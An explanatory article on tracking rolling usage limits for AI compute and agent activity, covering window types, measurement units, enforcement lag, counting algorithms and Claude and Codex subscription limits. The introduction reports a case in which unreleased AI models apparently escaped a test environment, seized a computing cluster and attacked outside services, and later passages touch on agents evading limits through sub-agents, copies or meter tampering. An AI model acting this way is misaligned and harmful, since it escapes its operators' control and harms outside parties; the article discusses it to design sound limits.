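# Tracking rolling usage limits on AI compute and agent activity

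## What a rolling usage limit is and what keeping one requires

A rolling usage limit caps how much of something a person, company or program may use over the most recent period of a fixed length, such as the last five hours or 90 days. AI companies set such limits for their subscribers, businesses set them on their software's spending on AI models, and road-safety regulators apply them to truck drivers' working hours. Some recent proposals would extend them to the computing power that AI developers use.

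Whoever enforces a rolling usage limit has to know the total usage. One way is continuous tracking, which keeps the total current enough to decide whether the next use may go ahead. The other is reconstruction, which works out past totals afterwards from logs, bills, declarations or physical traces such as a building's electricity consumption.

The most common reason to limit usage is to keep a few heavy users from crowding out the rest when a provider has a fixed stock of machines. Limits also control cost, because a program that calls a paid AI model can run up a bill overnight. A newer reason is to limit how much AI agents can do. Agents are programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, running commands and calling other software. In July 2026, according to a report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, instances of unreleased OpenAI models broke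 out of an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. A usage cap could have limited how much work those models did before somebody intervened, provided they could not tamper with the meter, but it would not have made them behave better. Limits can also be used to pace AI development, for instance by moving computing power away from the riskiest automated research.

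### The rolling total and other ways of counting

Let *W* be the length of the period and *L* the cap. The rolling total *U*(*t*) is the sum of all usage after time *t* − *W* and up to time *t*. The limit requires that *U*(*t*) ≤ *L* at every *t*. When usage is continuous, as on a busy chip, the sum becomes the integral of the usage rate over the same interval.

Each use drops out of the total exactly *W* after it happened, so an exact count requires the time and size of every use. Operators often approximate the count, using methods described in the next section. Over the long run, the average rate cannot exceed *L*/*W*, but the rule doesn't limit speed within the period. With a limit of 100 requests in any hour, a user can send all 100 in the first second and then wait. Operators who worry about bursts add another limit with a shorter period.

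A fixed window, by contrast, has set start and end times, and the count returns to zero when it ends. Suppose the limit is 100 uses an hour and each window starts on the hour. A user can make 100 uses at 10:59 and another 100 at 11:01, for a total of 200 in two minutes, without breaking the rule. Any stretch of length *W* can overlap two neighbouring windows, so the worst case under a fixed window is twice the limit. A rolling limit of 100 would refuse the later batch until 11:59, when the earlier one expires.

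A session window also has a fixed length, but it starts with the user's first request. If the window lasts five hours and the first request comes at 9:20, the count runs until 14:20. The doubling is still possible, because a user who saves the whole allowance for 14:15 can use a fresh one a few minutes after the window closes. A lifetime total never expires, so a user who slows down regains no allowance. It suits a prepaid balance or a grant for a single project, where the aim is to limit total use.

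### What each unit leaves out

Requests are the easiest thing to count, but a request can be anything from a one-line question to an instruction to rewrite a large program. Tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, are a better measure of the amount of work. But a token from a large model takes far more computation than a token from a small one, so a total that mixes models is not a consistent measure of computation.

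Measuring usage in dollars makes it comparable across models. The network company Cloudflare runs a gateway, a service that passes requests from a customer's software to AI providers. Cloudflare's *Spend limits* distinguishes caps on the number of requests from dollar budgets, which a customer can set over a rolling or a fixed window. The gateway calculates the cost of each request from its token count and the model's price. Cloudflare calls this a best-effort estimate and refers customers to the provider's dashboard for the exact bill, so the two records of the same usage can differ without any misreporting. If a model's price falls, a customer can use it more under the same dollar limit.

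The usual unit for hardware is the chip-hour, which is one AI chip allocated or running for one hour. The choice between allocated and running matters because a customer who reserves 1,000 chips for a day and leaves half of them idle has 24,000 allocated chip-hours but only 12,000 running ones. An hour on a new chip can also deliver several times the arithmetic of an hour on an old one. Counting floating-point operations (FLOP) avoids this problem by measuring the arithmetic directly.

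A FLOP count doesn't measure how much the arithmetic achieves. OpenAI's 2020 analysis *AI and efficiency* gives an example from machine translation, where the Transformer, a neural network design, surpassed an earlier system called seq2seq three years later with 61 times less training compute. OpenAI compared compute in different years to dollars that need adjusting for inflation. The same objection has come up in the debate on pacing. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi quotes a staff member of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, who wrote in a personal capacity that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research appears to come from gains in compute efficiency. If so, a FLOP limit that stays at the same number for years permits increasingly capable systems.

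### Choices behind the action-hour

An action-hour is one hour of activity by one agent instance, so ten instances active for an hour use ten. The unit appeals to people who want to limit what agents do rather than what they cost, but it has no standard definition. Companies have begun to count something similar. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents, which employees direct, worked six hours for every hour worked by employees at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Business Today's article on the study, *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the combined hours of interactive and autonomous agents first passed human hours in March 2026.

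Anyone who turns such a count into a limit has to decide whether to include the time agents spend waiting. Business Today reports that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. On that reading, an agent with a ten-hour session worked for about two hours, and counting the whole session gives about five times as much usage as counting only the work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, instead attributes 80% of session *delays* to agents waiting on people. That wording doesn't establish how much of a session the delays take up, so the factor of five is uncertain.

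Exempting all waiting creates a loophole, because an agent can start a six-hour computation and sit idle while the chips run. A workable rule would probably exempt time spent waiting for a person but count time spent waiting for a job the agent launched itself.

Text generation is similarly hard to count. A model may write out its reasoning for twenty minutes and then run a command that takes one second. If only the command counts, almost all of the work goes unrecorded. If generation counts too, faster hardware lowers the recorded usage, since an agent that writes the same text in half the time uses half the action-hours. Action-hours measure time, and the amount of work done in an hour depends on the model and the machine.

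Agents can also start sub-agents to work on parts of a task in parallel. A parent agent that starts five sub-agents and waits an hour for their results uses one action-hour if the limit counts only the parent, five if it counts only working agents, and six if it counts every open agent. Counting only the parent would make the limit easy to get around, because an agent could hand all its work to sub-agents whose time isn't counted.

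Copies pose the same problem on a larger scale. Cloudflare's gateway lets a customer either split a budget by agent identifier, so that each agent has its own, or have all agents share one. If each agent has a budget of ten hours, 100 copies can use 1,000 hours in total. A limit on the total has to count every copy's usage against the person or organisation that launched it, and it must be harder for that party to create new identities than new agents.

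The timer also has to be fairly precise. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study in which Claude Code, the company's programming agent, works for a median of about 45 seconds per step without human intervention. A timer that rounds each step up to a full minute overcounts a typical one by a third. At the 99.9th percentile, steps grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. If the meter reports only when a step ends, the total doesn't include any of that time until then.

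### From the meter to the response

Keeping a limit takes a series of steps, and a fault in any of them makes the result unreliable. A meter, such as a token counter, job timer or power meter, measures usage. Attribution assigns the measured amount to an account, and a ledger totals the amounts by account and time. The decision step compares the total with the limit, and a response follows.

Attribution often gets less attention than metering. When a user logs in through Cloudflare's access system, the gateway automatically attaches that user's identifier to each request. Requests that software makes with a service token, a credential used in place of a person's login, do not include this identifier. Customers who do not use the access system have to label requests themselves, so their per-user budgets are only as reliable as those labels.

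Some limits also depend on what the usage was for. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, describes how the company divides its computing power. In a sample week in July, about 6% of its compute for AI research went to safety work, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic cautiously classed compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. Counting that compute as safety work would have given a higher share from the same meter readings. Any limit on a particular kind of research would need a convention for such mixed cases, and the developer would have a motive to argue for a lenient one.

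When usage reaches the limit, the mildest response is to send an alert and let a person decide what to do. The operator can instead slow the user down, refuse new requests, or stop work in progress. Stopping work takes effect soonest but loses whatever the interrupted job had not yet saved. Cloudflare's gateway refuses new requests by default, but a customer can have it send them to a cheaper model once the budget for an expensive one runs out.

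Checking every action before it runs is feasible even with a great many agents. Anthropic does this for safety, without regard to volume. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, every agent action passes through an online monitor before execution. The monitor analysed more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system analyses what agents have already done and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, about 50 of which reach a human. These are the company's own figures. A usage limit could work the same way, with a check before each action and a later review of the records, but the first check would also need an up-to-date total.

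### Lag, overshoot and reservations

Every ledger is somewhat out of date. Lag is the time between a use and its appearance in the total that the operator checks. Overshoot is the usage beyond the limit that happens before enforcement takes effect. If usage runs at a steady rate *r* and the lag is *d*, the ledger always omits the most recent *r* × *d* of usage. When the recorded total reaches the limit *L*, the true total is *L* + *r* × *d*, so the overshoot is *r* × *d*. Any delay in responding also counts as part of *d*.

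Mint and CNA, both citing Anthropic's September post, report that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. If all of them were active around the clock, they would use 720,000 action-hours a day, or 500 a minute, and a ledger running ten minutes late would omit 5,000 action-hours. If they spent four-fifths of their time waiting and the rule exempted waiting, the daily total would fall to 144,000 and the ledger would omit 1,000.

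Now suppose that someone limits these agents to 600,000 action-hours in any 24 hours, and that all 30,000 start at midnight with an empty ledger. The true total reaches the limit at 20:00, but the ledger doesn't show this until 20:10. If the operator then stops every agent at once, the total stands at 605,000. The earliest action-hours begin to expire at midnight, and the total returns to 600,000 at 00:10, after the agents have been idle for four hours. If the operator had run only 25,000 agents from the start, the total would have levelled off at the limit and no stop would have been necessary.

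An operator who cannot shorten the lag can act early, at 595,000 in this case. The margin has to be based on the highest rate the agents could reach. If their number doubled during the last ten minutes, they would use 10,000 action-hours in that time and overshoot the limit by 5,000 despite the margin.

Reservation avoids the guess by setting aside the most that an operation could use before it starts. The operation may begin only if that amount fits under the limit. When it ends, settlement replaces the reserved amount with the measured one. Suppose 5,000 action-hours remain and each new task reserves one. At most 5,000 tasks can start, however quickly the requests arrive. A task that finishes in 12 minutes settles at 0.2 action-hours and releases the other 0.8 for other tasks. The limit holds only if the ledger records reservations immediately and something halts any task that reaches its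 maximum. Reservation also ties up capacity, since those 5,000 tasks would block all others while using perhaps a fifth of what they reserved. Cloudflare's gateway instead checks the budget before it forwards a request and records the cost after the request completes, so a burst of simultaneous requests can briefly exceed the limit.

With reconstruction, the lag is as long as the gap between audits. An auditor who examined the 30,000 agents once every 30 days could find up to 21.6 million action-hours that no earlier check had covered. The auditor could then correct the ledger, send a bill or impose a penalty, but it would be too late to prevent the work.

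## Methods for counting a rolling total

An exact rolling total requires a record of every use. A small service can keep one, but a service with millions of users or very long periods may not be able to, so many operators use methods that store only a few numbers per user. The four common methods are the timestamped log, sub-window buckets, the two-window estimate and the refilling allowance. They differ in how much memory they use and in how far a user can exceed the limit without the operator noticing.

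### The timestamped log

The most direct method is to store the time of every use. When a request arrives, the program deletes the entries older than *W* and counts the rest. If the count is below the limit, it accepts the request and adds a new entry.

A program can often enforce a rolling limit without counting requests. *Rate Limiting Strategies*, from the documentation of the Python library limits, describes a check on a single entry. With a limit of ten requests a minute, a new request may proceed if the tenth most recent one is at least a minute old. Suppose a client sends one request at 10 seconds, two at 20 seconds, four at 30 and three at 50. A request at 71 seconds succeeds because the tenth most recent entry is 61 seconds old. Another request at 72 seconds fails because the tenth most recent entry is now one of the two from 20 seconds, which is 52 seconds old.

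This shortcut works only when every use counts as one. For tokens or dollars, each entry needs an amount as well as a time, and the program adds up the amounts. llm-budget-window, a library for the Rust programming language, does this for calls to language models. A customer can combine a cap of one dollar a minute with one of ten dollars an hour. Each window keeps its own list of calls, so a one-day window holds every call from the last 24 hours.

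A log of request timestamps gives the exact total, but its memory grows with the limit. Guan (2026), in *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems*, puts a timestamp at 8 bytes, so the log for a million users with a limit of 100 requests each needs up to 800 megabytes. A fixed-window counter takes 16 bytes per user, or 16 megabytes in total. With a limit of 10,000 requests, the log would need up to 80 gigabytes.

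Processing can become a problem before memory does. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites, used to enforce its weekly limits by scanning a database table and counting the matching rows. Frank (2025) explains in *Scaling Our Rate Limits to Prepare for a Billion Active Certificates* that the scans eventually put the databases' reliability at risk. ClassDojo, which makes a classroom app, describes a similar problem in *Even Better Rate Limiting* (2021). The faster a user sent requests, the more expired entries the program had to delete, so a flood of requests from one address could slow down the system meant to stop it.

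### Buckets within the window

A method that needs less storage divides time into short intervals, or buckets, and stores one count for each. A 24-hour limit with hourly buckets needs 25 counts per user, however many uses there are. The extra count is needed because the window usually starts partway through a bucket. At 10:30, for example, the window goes back to 10:30 yesterday, so yesterday's count for 10:00 to 11:00 includes some uses that have expired and some that haven't.

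The operator can count that oldest bucket in full, leave it out, or count part of it. If the operator counts it in full, the recorded total is never below the true one, so users can't exceed the limit, but a use at 10:05 stays in the total until 11:00 the next day, 55 minutes longer than it should. If the operator leaves it out, a user can exceed the limit by as much as the bucket contains. Counting part of it, in proportion to the time still inside the window, is accurate only if the uses came at an even rate.

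Shorter buckets reduce the error. With one-minute buckets, usage stays in the total at most a minute too long, but a 24-hour limit needs 1,441 counts per user.

### The two-window estimate

ClassDojo instead made each bucket as long as the window. The program stores one count for the current period and one for the previous period, and weights the previous count by the share of that period still inside the window. In the company's tests, this reduced the database's processor load from about 40% to about 1%.

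Suppose the limit is 100 uses an hour. A user made 80 uses in the previous clock hour and has made 30 in the first 15 minutes of this one. The rolling one-hour window still includes the last 45 minutes of the previous hour, so the estimated total is 80 × 0.75 + 30 = 90, and the program accepts up to ten more uses.

The estimate is correct if the 80 uses were spread evenly over the previous hour. If they all came late in that hour, none has expired and the true total is 110, so the user is already over the limit even though the program would allow ten more uses. If they all came in the first quarter of that hour, all have expired and the true total is 30, so the program will refuse requests that the limit permits.

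In the worst case, usage can reach almost twice the limit. Suppose the limit is 100 uses an hour and a user makes 100 uses at 10:59, after two idle hours. At 11:00 the estimate is 100 and the program refuses everything. But the weight of the old count falls steadily, so the user can make 50 more uses by 11:30 and a total of 96 more by 11:58. The uses from 10:59 are still less than an hour old, so the true total is 196. A fixed window would have allowed the second batch all at once, whereas the estimate spreads it over the hour.

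The method does well on ordinary traffic. Desgats, in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, describes Cloudflare's analysis of 400 million requests from 270,000 sources. The estimate differed from the actual rate by 6% on average and led to the wrong decision for 0.003% of requests. Three sources that exceeded the threshold by less than 15% were allowed through. These figures are a poor guide to how the method performs when a user knows where the boundaries fall and times requests around them.

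ClassDojo suggests shorter buckets where the two-window estimate isn't accurate enough. In its example, the limit is 100 requests a minute and a user sends 100 just before the minute ends. Sixteen seconds later, the estimate allows 25 more. With 30-second buckets, the program would still refuse all 25.

### The refilling allowance

A refilling allowance, which engineers call a token bucket, is a balance that refills at a rate *r* up to a maximum *B*. These tokens are permissions, unrelated to the text tokens that language models process. When a request arrives, the program multiplies *r* by the time since the last update and adds the result to the balance, up to *B*. If the balance covers the request, the program accepts it and subtracts the amount requested. The program stores only the balance and the time of the last update, which take 16 bytes by Guan's count, whatever the limit is.

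The most that a user can spend in a window of length *W* follows from the balance. At the start of the window it is at most *B*, and the refill adds at most *rW* before the end. Since the balance can't go below zero, the user can't spend more than the two together:

usage in any window of length *W* ≤ *B* + *rW*

A bucket of 100 that refills at 100 an hour allows up to 200 uses in an hour, because a user with a full balance can use 100 units immediately and then each new unit as it arrives. This caps the long-run average at 100 an hour, but not the total in every rolling hour. To guarantee at most 100 uses in any hour, the operator has to keep the maximum balance plus the refill over the window (*B* + *rW*) at or below 100, for instance with a maximum of 20 and a refill of 80 an hour. The user can then make only 20 uses at once, and a steady user gets 80 an hour instead of 100.

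Operators may still prefer the refilling allowance because it is easier on users who run out. Under Let's Encrypt's week-long windows, subscribers could use up their entire limit in moments by repeating the same request, then have to wait for days. Let's Encrypt switched to a variant of the refilling allowance that stores only the time when the next request would be due at the steady rate. Each accepted request moves that time one interval later, and the program accepts early requests until the stored time is too far ahead of the clock. With one request per second and a tolerance of three, three requests can arrive back to back, and later ones have to wait. Frank reports that operations on the main database fell by 80% after this change and a move to a faster data store.

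Unlike the two-window estimate, the balance doesn't estimate a rolling total. A balance of 40 out of 100 could mean that the user made 60 uses a moment ago, or 160 over the last hour, so nobody can work out the hour's usage from the balance alone. The same is true of the decaying totals that some supercomputer centres keep, in which usage counts for less as it ages.

### Approximate counts with a guaranteed error

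*Maintaining Stream Statistics over Sliding Windows* (Datar, Gionis and colleagues, 2002) shows how little memory a rolling count needs if a small percentage error is acceptable. The paper considers how to track the number of ones among the last *N* elements of a stream of ones and zeros, so that the count is available at any moment. A one could stand for a second in which a use occurred, and a zero for a second without one.

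Counting the ones among the last *N* elements exactly takes memory proportional to *N*. A single counter isn't enough, because an old element expires at every step and the counter doesn't show whether it was a one or a zero. Keeping a count for each of several equal-length buckets can also give a large error, since most of the ones may be in the oldest bucket, part of which has expired.

Datar and colleagues' exponential histogram groups recent uses into small buckets and older uses into large ones. For each bucket, the program stores the number of uses and the time of the latest one. Each new use gets its own bucket. When too many buckets are the same size, the program merges the two oldest of them into one of twice the size and keeps the later of their two times. If this creates too many buckets of the next size, the program merges the two oldest of those in the same way, and so on. It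 deletes a bucket once the latest use in it has expired.

The paper gives an example that allows at most two buckets of each size. The sizes, from oldest to newest, start as 32, 32, 16, 8, 8, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 110. One more use adds a third bucket of size one, so the older two merge into a bucket of size two. There are now three buckets of size two, and the merging continues until the sizes are 32, 32, 16, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, for a total of 111.

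Only the oldest bucket can contain expired uses. Its latest use is still inside the window, so between 1 and 32 of its uses count, and the true total is between 80 and 111. The program subtracts half of the oldest bucket from 111 and reports 95, which is off by at most 16. An operator can reduce the error by allowing more buckets of each size before merging, which makes the oldest bucket a smaller part of the total.

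Keeping the relative error to at most *ε* takes O((1/*ε*) log² *N*) bits of memory, where O means "up to a constant factor". With *N* at one million and an error of 1%, the paper's formula gives about 780 buckets of 25 bits each, or 2.4 kilobytes, compared with 125 kilobytes for storing the million ones and zeros. Datar and colleagues also prove that no other method, even a randomised one, can reduce the memory required by more than a constant factor.

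The method also works for unequal amounts, such as tokens, by treating a use of 500 tokens as 500 uses at the same moment. If single amounts go up to *R*, the memory rises to O((1/*ε*)(log *N* + log *R*) log *N*) bits. The amounts must be positive, so an operator who reserves 1,000 tokens for a request and then measures 600 can't enter the difference as a negative use.

For a hard limit, the operator would count the oldest bucket in full, which never understates the total but doubles the possible error. With a limit of 100 requests, an exact log is so small that buckets are unnecessary. The space they save matters when a window contains millions of uses.

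### Usage that arrives at many servers

A large service runs on many servers, and one user's requests may reach any of them. The simplest way to keep a single total is a central counter that every server checks before serving a request. It is accurate as long as it checks the limit and records the use in one step, so that concurrent requests can't all pass before any of them is recorded. But every request has to wait for the counter to respond, and if the counter fails, no server can check the limit.

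Using a shared counter slows checks even when the counter is on the same computer. In *Benchmarks*, the Python library throttled-py's test of its own speed, a single-threaded program made about 265,000 sliding-window checks a second in its own memory, but about 12,600 through Redis, a shared in-memory database running on the same computer. Cloudflare ruled out a central counter for its worldwide network because of the delay and the difficulty of keeping the counter available. According to Desgats, it counts separately in each data centre instead. This works because its network normally sends all the traffic from one internet address to the same data centre.

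Fixed shares avoid the wait completely. If ten servers divide a limit of 100, each can accept ten uses without consulting the others, and the total can't exceed 100. But a user whose requests all reach one server gets only ten uses. Giving each server the full limit would solve that problem but allow up to 1,000 uses.

As a compromise, each server can fetch a block of allowance and request more when it runs out. Databricks, a data-processing software company, considered this for its own services. According to ByteByteGo's *High Performance Rate Limiting at Databricks*, its engineers found too many awkward cases at startup and when blocks expired or ran out. They also considered checking only a sample of requests, which works for large limits but not small ones.

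At Databricks, each client of the rate-limiting service accepts or refuses requests locally and reports its counts about every 100 milliseconds. Under the old design, each check crossed the network twice, and the slowest 1% took at least 10 to 20 milliseconds. daily.dev's *High Performance Rate Limiting at Databricks* says the redesign, which also moved the counters into the service's own memory, cut those delays roughly tenfold.

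Servers that report their counts at intervals can exceed the limit by up to their combined rate of use multiplied by the time between reports. Ten servers that each handle 50 uses a second can exceed it by 50 if they report every tenth of a second, and by 5,000 if they report every ten seconds.

### How few messages are enough

Frequent reports are wasteful when the total is far below the limit. In *Algorithms for Distributed Functional Monitoring*, Cormode, Muthukrishnan and Yi worked out how many messages are necessary. In their model, *k* servers communicate with a coordinator, which must raise an alarm after the total passes (1 − *ε*)*L* and no later than when it reaches *L*. Knowing the exact total at every moment takes one message per use, but the alarm takes far fewer because the servers can stay silent while the total cannot yet have reached the limit.

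*Continuous Distributed Monitoring* (Cormode, 2012) describes the procedure in rounds. For example, with ten servers and a limit of 100,000 uses, each server starts by sending the coordinator a message for every 5,000 uses. After ten messages, the coordinator has counted 50,000. Each server may have up to 4,999 unreported uses, so the true total is still below 100,000. The coordinator then tells the servers to report every 2,500 uses. After ten more messages, it has counted 75,000, and fewer than 25,000 uses remain unreported.

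The gap halves in every round. After seven rounds, the coordinator has counted about 99,200 uses and can raise the alarm, because the total is within 1% of the limit and has not passed it. If messages arrive without delay, the procedure takes 70 reports and at most 70 replies, compared with 100,000 messages for an exact count.

In general, *k* servers send O(*k* log(1/*ε*)) bits for an error of *ε*, regardless of the size of the limit. Cormode and colleagues prove that methods without randomness can't use much less communication. If the servers instead report at random and the operator accepts a small chance of a wrong answer, the number of bits no longer depends on the number of servers, but it grows with 1/*ε*². For an error of 1% that factor is 10,000, so randomness reduces communication only with more than a thousand servers, ignoring constant factors.

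### When the total can fall

The procedure relies on a total that never falls. Once the coordinator has counted 50,000 uses towards a lifetime total, they stay in it, so each round starts closer to the limit than the one before. A rolling total, however, may reach 99,000 in the afternoon, fall to 60,000 overnight and rise again the next morning. The coordinator then needs updates on decreases as well as increases, or it will keep refusing uses that the limit now permits.

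Chan, Lam and colleagues (2009), in *Continuous Monitoring of Distributed Data Streams over a Time-based Sliding Window*, gave the first mathematical analysis of how much communication this requires. In their method for simple counting, each server keeps its own rolling count and reports it whenever it has risen or fallen by a set percentage since the last report. The coordinator adds up the latest figures. If that percentage is 1%, a lifetime count that grows from 100 to 10,000 triggers at most about 460 reports, and it makes that climb only once. A rolling count that makes the same climb every day and falls back every night can trigger about 460 reports each way, every day.

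Expiry also makes it harder to bound how much data the servers must send. Each report on a lifetime total means that the count has grown by another 1%, so the final count limits the number of reports. A rolling count has no such limit because it can rise and fall indefinitely. Chan and colleagues bounded the communication by tracking the sets of uses that arrive or expire between reports. They show that if *N* uses arrive or expire within one window, the servers must send on the order of (*k*/*ε*) log(*εN*/*k*) bits in the worst case, and that no method can do substantially better. The formula is the same for a lifetime total, except that *N* then covers the entire history, so the bound applies once instead of to every window.

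Alternatively, the servers can send timestamped batches, such as one count per minute, so that the coordinator can remove expired uses itself. The servers then don't have to report decreases, but they have to keep sending batches even when the total is far from the limit. In his 2012 survey, Cormode noted that the theory had advanced much further than its use in practice. Cloudflare and Databricks chose simpler designs, in which servers update shared counts after the uses have happened.

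### Late, duplicated and misdated records

Records can arrive late or out of order. Suppose the limit is 100 uses in any hour and the ledger shows 70 uses between 10:30 and 10:45. A server handles another 40 at 10:50, loses its connection and delivers the record at 11:20. If the ledger is a log, the operator enters the 40 uses with a timestamp of 10:50. The corrected total is 110, so the user went over the limit by ten at 10:50 and is still over it at 11:20. The late uses expire at 11:50, an hour after they occurred.

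If a two-window estimate adds the 40 uses to the current hour, it will count them in full until noon and in part until 13:00, 70 minutes after they should have expired. The operator could add them to the previous hour instead if the record includes when the uses happened and the program still has that hour's count.

A refilling allowance is harder to correct. If a user with a full balance of 100 and a refill of 100 an hour makes those 40 uses at 10:50 and no others, the balance should be full again by 11:14. If the program deducts 40 when the record arrives at 11:20, the balance falls to 60 when it should still be 100. The right adjustment depends on how the balance changed between 10:50 and 11:20, which the program did not record.

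Late records also increase the number of messages between servers. Chan and colleagues find that if records can arrive up to *d* after the use, their method sends *W*/(*W* − *d*) times as many messages, where *W* is the length of the window. For a 24-hour window, that is a third more messages with delays of up to six hours, and 24 times as many with delays of up to 23 hours. A record that arrives more than *W* after the use doesn't affect the current total, but it can still show that somebody broke the limit in the past.

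Duplicates usually come from retries. A server sends a record that arrives, but it receives no confirmation and sends the record again. A bare counter then counts the use twice and keeps no details that would reveal the error. A log can discard the second copy if every use has a unique identifier. The server has to create that identifier when the use happens and send the same one with each retry, because a new identifier would make the copy look like a new use. Identifiers also prevent undercounting. Guan's basic design stores entries under their timestamps, so two real uses in the same instant would become one, and Guan recommends adding a random identifier to tell them apart.

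When servers' clocks disagree, the window shifts. If a server's clock is five minutes slow, its uses look five minutes older than they are and expire five minutes early. At 20 uses a minute, the total omits 100 uses that should still count. A fast clock keeps uses in the total too long. A five-minute error matters little for a weekly limit, but it makes a one-minute limit meaningless. With a refilling allowance, a clock that jumps forward by an hour adds an hour's refill at once.

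The operator can avoid these differences by dating every use with the central ledger's clock, but then a record that arrives 30 minutes late is dated 30 minutes too late. Storing both the server's time and the arrival time is safer. If a server's clock turns out to have been five minutes slow all morning, the operator can correct the times of its entries and recalculate the total, which isn't possible with a counter that doesn't store individual entries.

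Correcting a log can't undo uses the program has already allowed, and the log misses any use whose record doesn't reach it. Reading the log on every request is also too slow for some services. They can check each use against a fast counter instead, write the full records to a log in the background, and reset the counter to the log's total at regular intervals. An error in the counter then lasts only until the next reset, as long as the records have arrived by then.

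## Subscription limits on Claude, Codex and other AI services

Most people who run into a limit on AI use are subscribers. They pay a flat monthly fee for an allowance that renews every few hours or every week. The company measures and records their use, decides how much each kind of use counts against the allowance, and can change any of this at short notice. Subscribers usually see only the percentage they have used.

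### Claude's five-hour and weekly limits

Most paid Claude plans have both a five-hour limit and a weekly limit. According to Anthropic's help page, the five-hour period starts when the subscriber sends a first message, and the limit resets in full five hours later. The weekly limit resets at a fixed day and time that Anthropic assigns to the account. Use of the Claude website, the desktop app and Claude Code counts towards the same allowance. Some plans also have a separate weekly limit for Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models.

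The five-hour limit is therefore a session window and the weekly limit a fixed window, but guides often call them rolling. A guide by the software company Verdent describes the five-hour limit as covering usage in the last 300 minutes. ccclub's *Claude Code limits, explained*, from the makers of a usage tracker, reports that Anthropic's documentation for the Claude Code status line calls the window rolling but gives it a single reset time. The help page describes a full reset at a set time, which a rolling limit doesn't have. In the status-line documentation, "rolling" probably means only that the window can start at any time of day.

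Suppose a subscriber sends a short message at 9:00, does nothing until 13:50 and then uses the rest of the allowance in one burst. The session window closes at 14:00, so the subscriber gets a full allowance ten minutes after the burst. Under a true rolling limit, only the short message would have expired by 14:00, leaving the subscriber almost no allowance until 18:50. The difference is smaller for steady use. If the subscriber had used the allowance evenly between 9:00 and 13:50, a rolling limit would start returning it at 14:00 and would have returned about a fifth of it by 15:00.

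Subscribers can also choose when a session window starts. Someone who works from 9:00 to 14:00 can send a trivial message at 6:30, so that the window resets at 11:30 instead of 14:00 and they have two allowances for the same five hours of work. The early message would not help under a rolling limit.

Claude for Government may work slightly differently. Its seven-day window may also start with the first message, because Anthropic's help page for those accounts lists "Starts when a message is sent" as a possible status for either window.

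### What uses up the allowance

Messages use different amounts of both limits, depending on the length and complexity of the conversation, the features in use, the model, and the effort level, which controls how much work the model does for an answer. Long conversations use more because Claude processes the whole conversation again with every message. If each exchange adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes a total of 210,000 tokens over twenty exchanges, although the conversation is 20,000 tokens long.

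Prompt caching reduces this usage. The service keeps the processed conversation for a while, so it doesn't have to process the old text again. It deletes the stored copy after a period of inactivity, which is why the first message after a break can use much more of the allowance.

The choice of model also affects how quickly subscribers reach their limits. In January 2026, Anthropic's help page for business plans warned that Opus 4.5 used up the weekly limit faster than the smaller Sonnet model, but gave no ratio. Lydia Hallie of Anthropic later said that, among the models then current, Opus used it up roughly twice as fast as Sonnet, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude Code's usage drain comes down to peak-hour caps*.

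On government accounts, a reply that the user cancels halfway still counts toward the usage limit. If a request fails on Anthropic's side before Claude starts responding, Anthropic returns the allowance.

### Why Anthropic added a weekly limit

A week contains 33 full five-hour windows. A person working eight hours a day, five days a week, opens about ten of them, while an agent running around the clock can use all 33. A five-hour allowance large enough for a busy afternoon therefore lets the agent consume more than three times as much in a week as a person who uses the full allowance in every window they open.

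Under Anthropic's first guideline, subscribers to Max, then the top plan, could start up to 50 five-hour sessions a month, after which Anthropic might restrict their access, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in July. An agent running continuously would start 144 sessions in a 30-day month.

Later that month, Anthropic announced the weekly limit in an email that Stark Insider (2025) reproduced. The limit, which Anthropic expected to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, took effect on 28 August alongside a second weekly limit for Opus 4. Anthropic blamed people who shared or resold accounts and people who ran Claude "24/7 in the background". Both practices can keep an account busy while a single person would be asleep, and a five-hour limit does little to prevent that.

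The email also gave an estimate of 140 to 280 hours of Sonnet 4 a week for most subscribers to the $100 plan. A subscriber could reach the upper figure only by running sessions in parallel, since a week has 168 hours.

Heavy agent use under a flat fee is expensive for the provider. PYMNTS's *Third-Party Agents Lose Access as Anthropic Tightens Claude Usage Rules* describes an agent that handles a developer's email and calendar overnight and by morning has used more compute than most subscribers use in a month. The weekly limit caps that cost, but a subscriber can reach it early and lose access for days. According to ccclub, which cites Anthropic's documentation, a large group of agents working in parallel can use up the week's allowance before the first five-hour window ends.

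### Five-hour limits that came and went

OpenAI has similar limits on Codex, its programming agent, and on the related ChatGPT Work. On 12 July 2026 it temporarily removed the five-hour limit for Plus, Business and Pro subscribers, according to a notice by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for both products (quoted in Willison, 2026). The limit returned for the $20-a-month Plus plan on 25 August. Mendes reports in *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users* that Sottiaux gave two reasons for restoring it. The limit spreads the load on OpenAI's machines, which lets the company keep the weekly allowance generous. It also protects new and casual users, who were accidentally using up a whole week's allowance and not understanding why they had lost access.

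The second reason fits a complaint in *Has the 5-hour usage session been removed from Codex CLI?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. A user believed a hidden five-hour limit was blocking them, because each time they hit the limit they saw a message about a reset in six days. Staff found that the user had used up the weekly allowance.

The returning five-hour limit was a problem for people who can work only at certain hours. In *Codex Rate Limits Discussion Thread*, a Plus subscriber with one to four free hours after work reported reaching the limit in under an hour and expected to leave some of the weekly allowance unused.

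More expensive plans were exempt from the five-hour limit. Sottiaux said Pro would stay exempt for the coming months, and according to OpenAI's *Premium seats are coming to ChatGPT Business* (2026), premium seats on the Business plan are also exempt.

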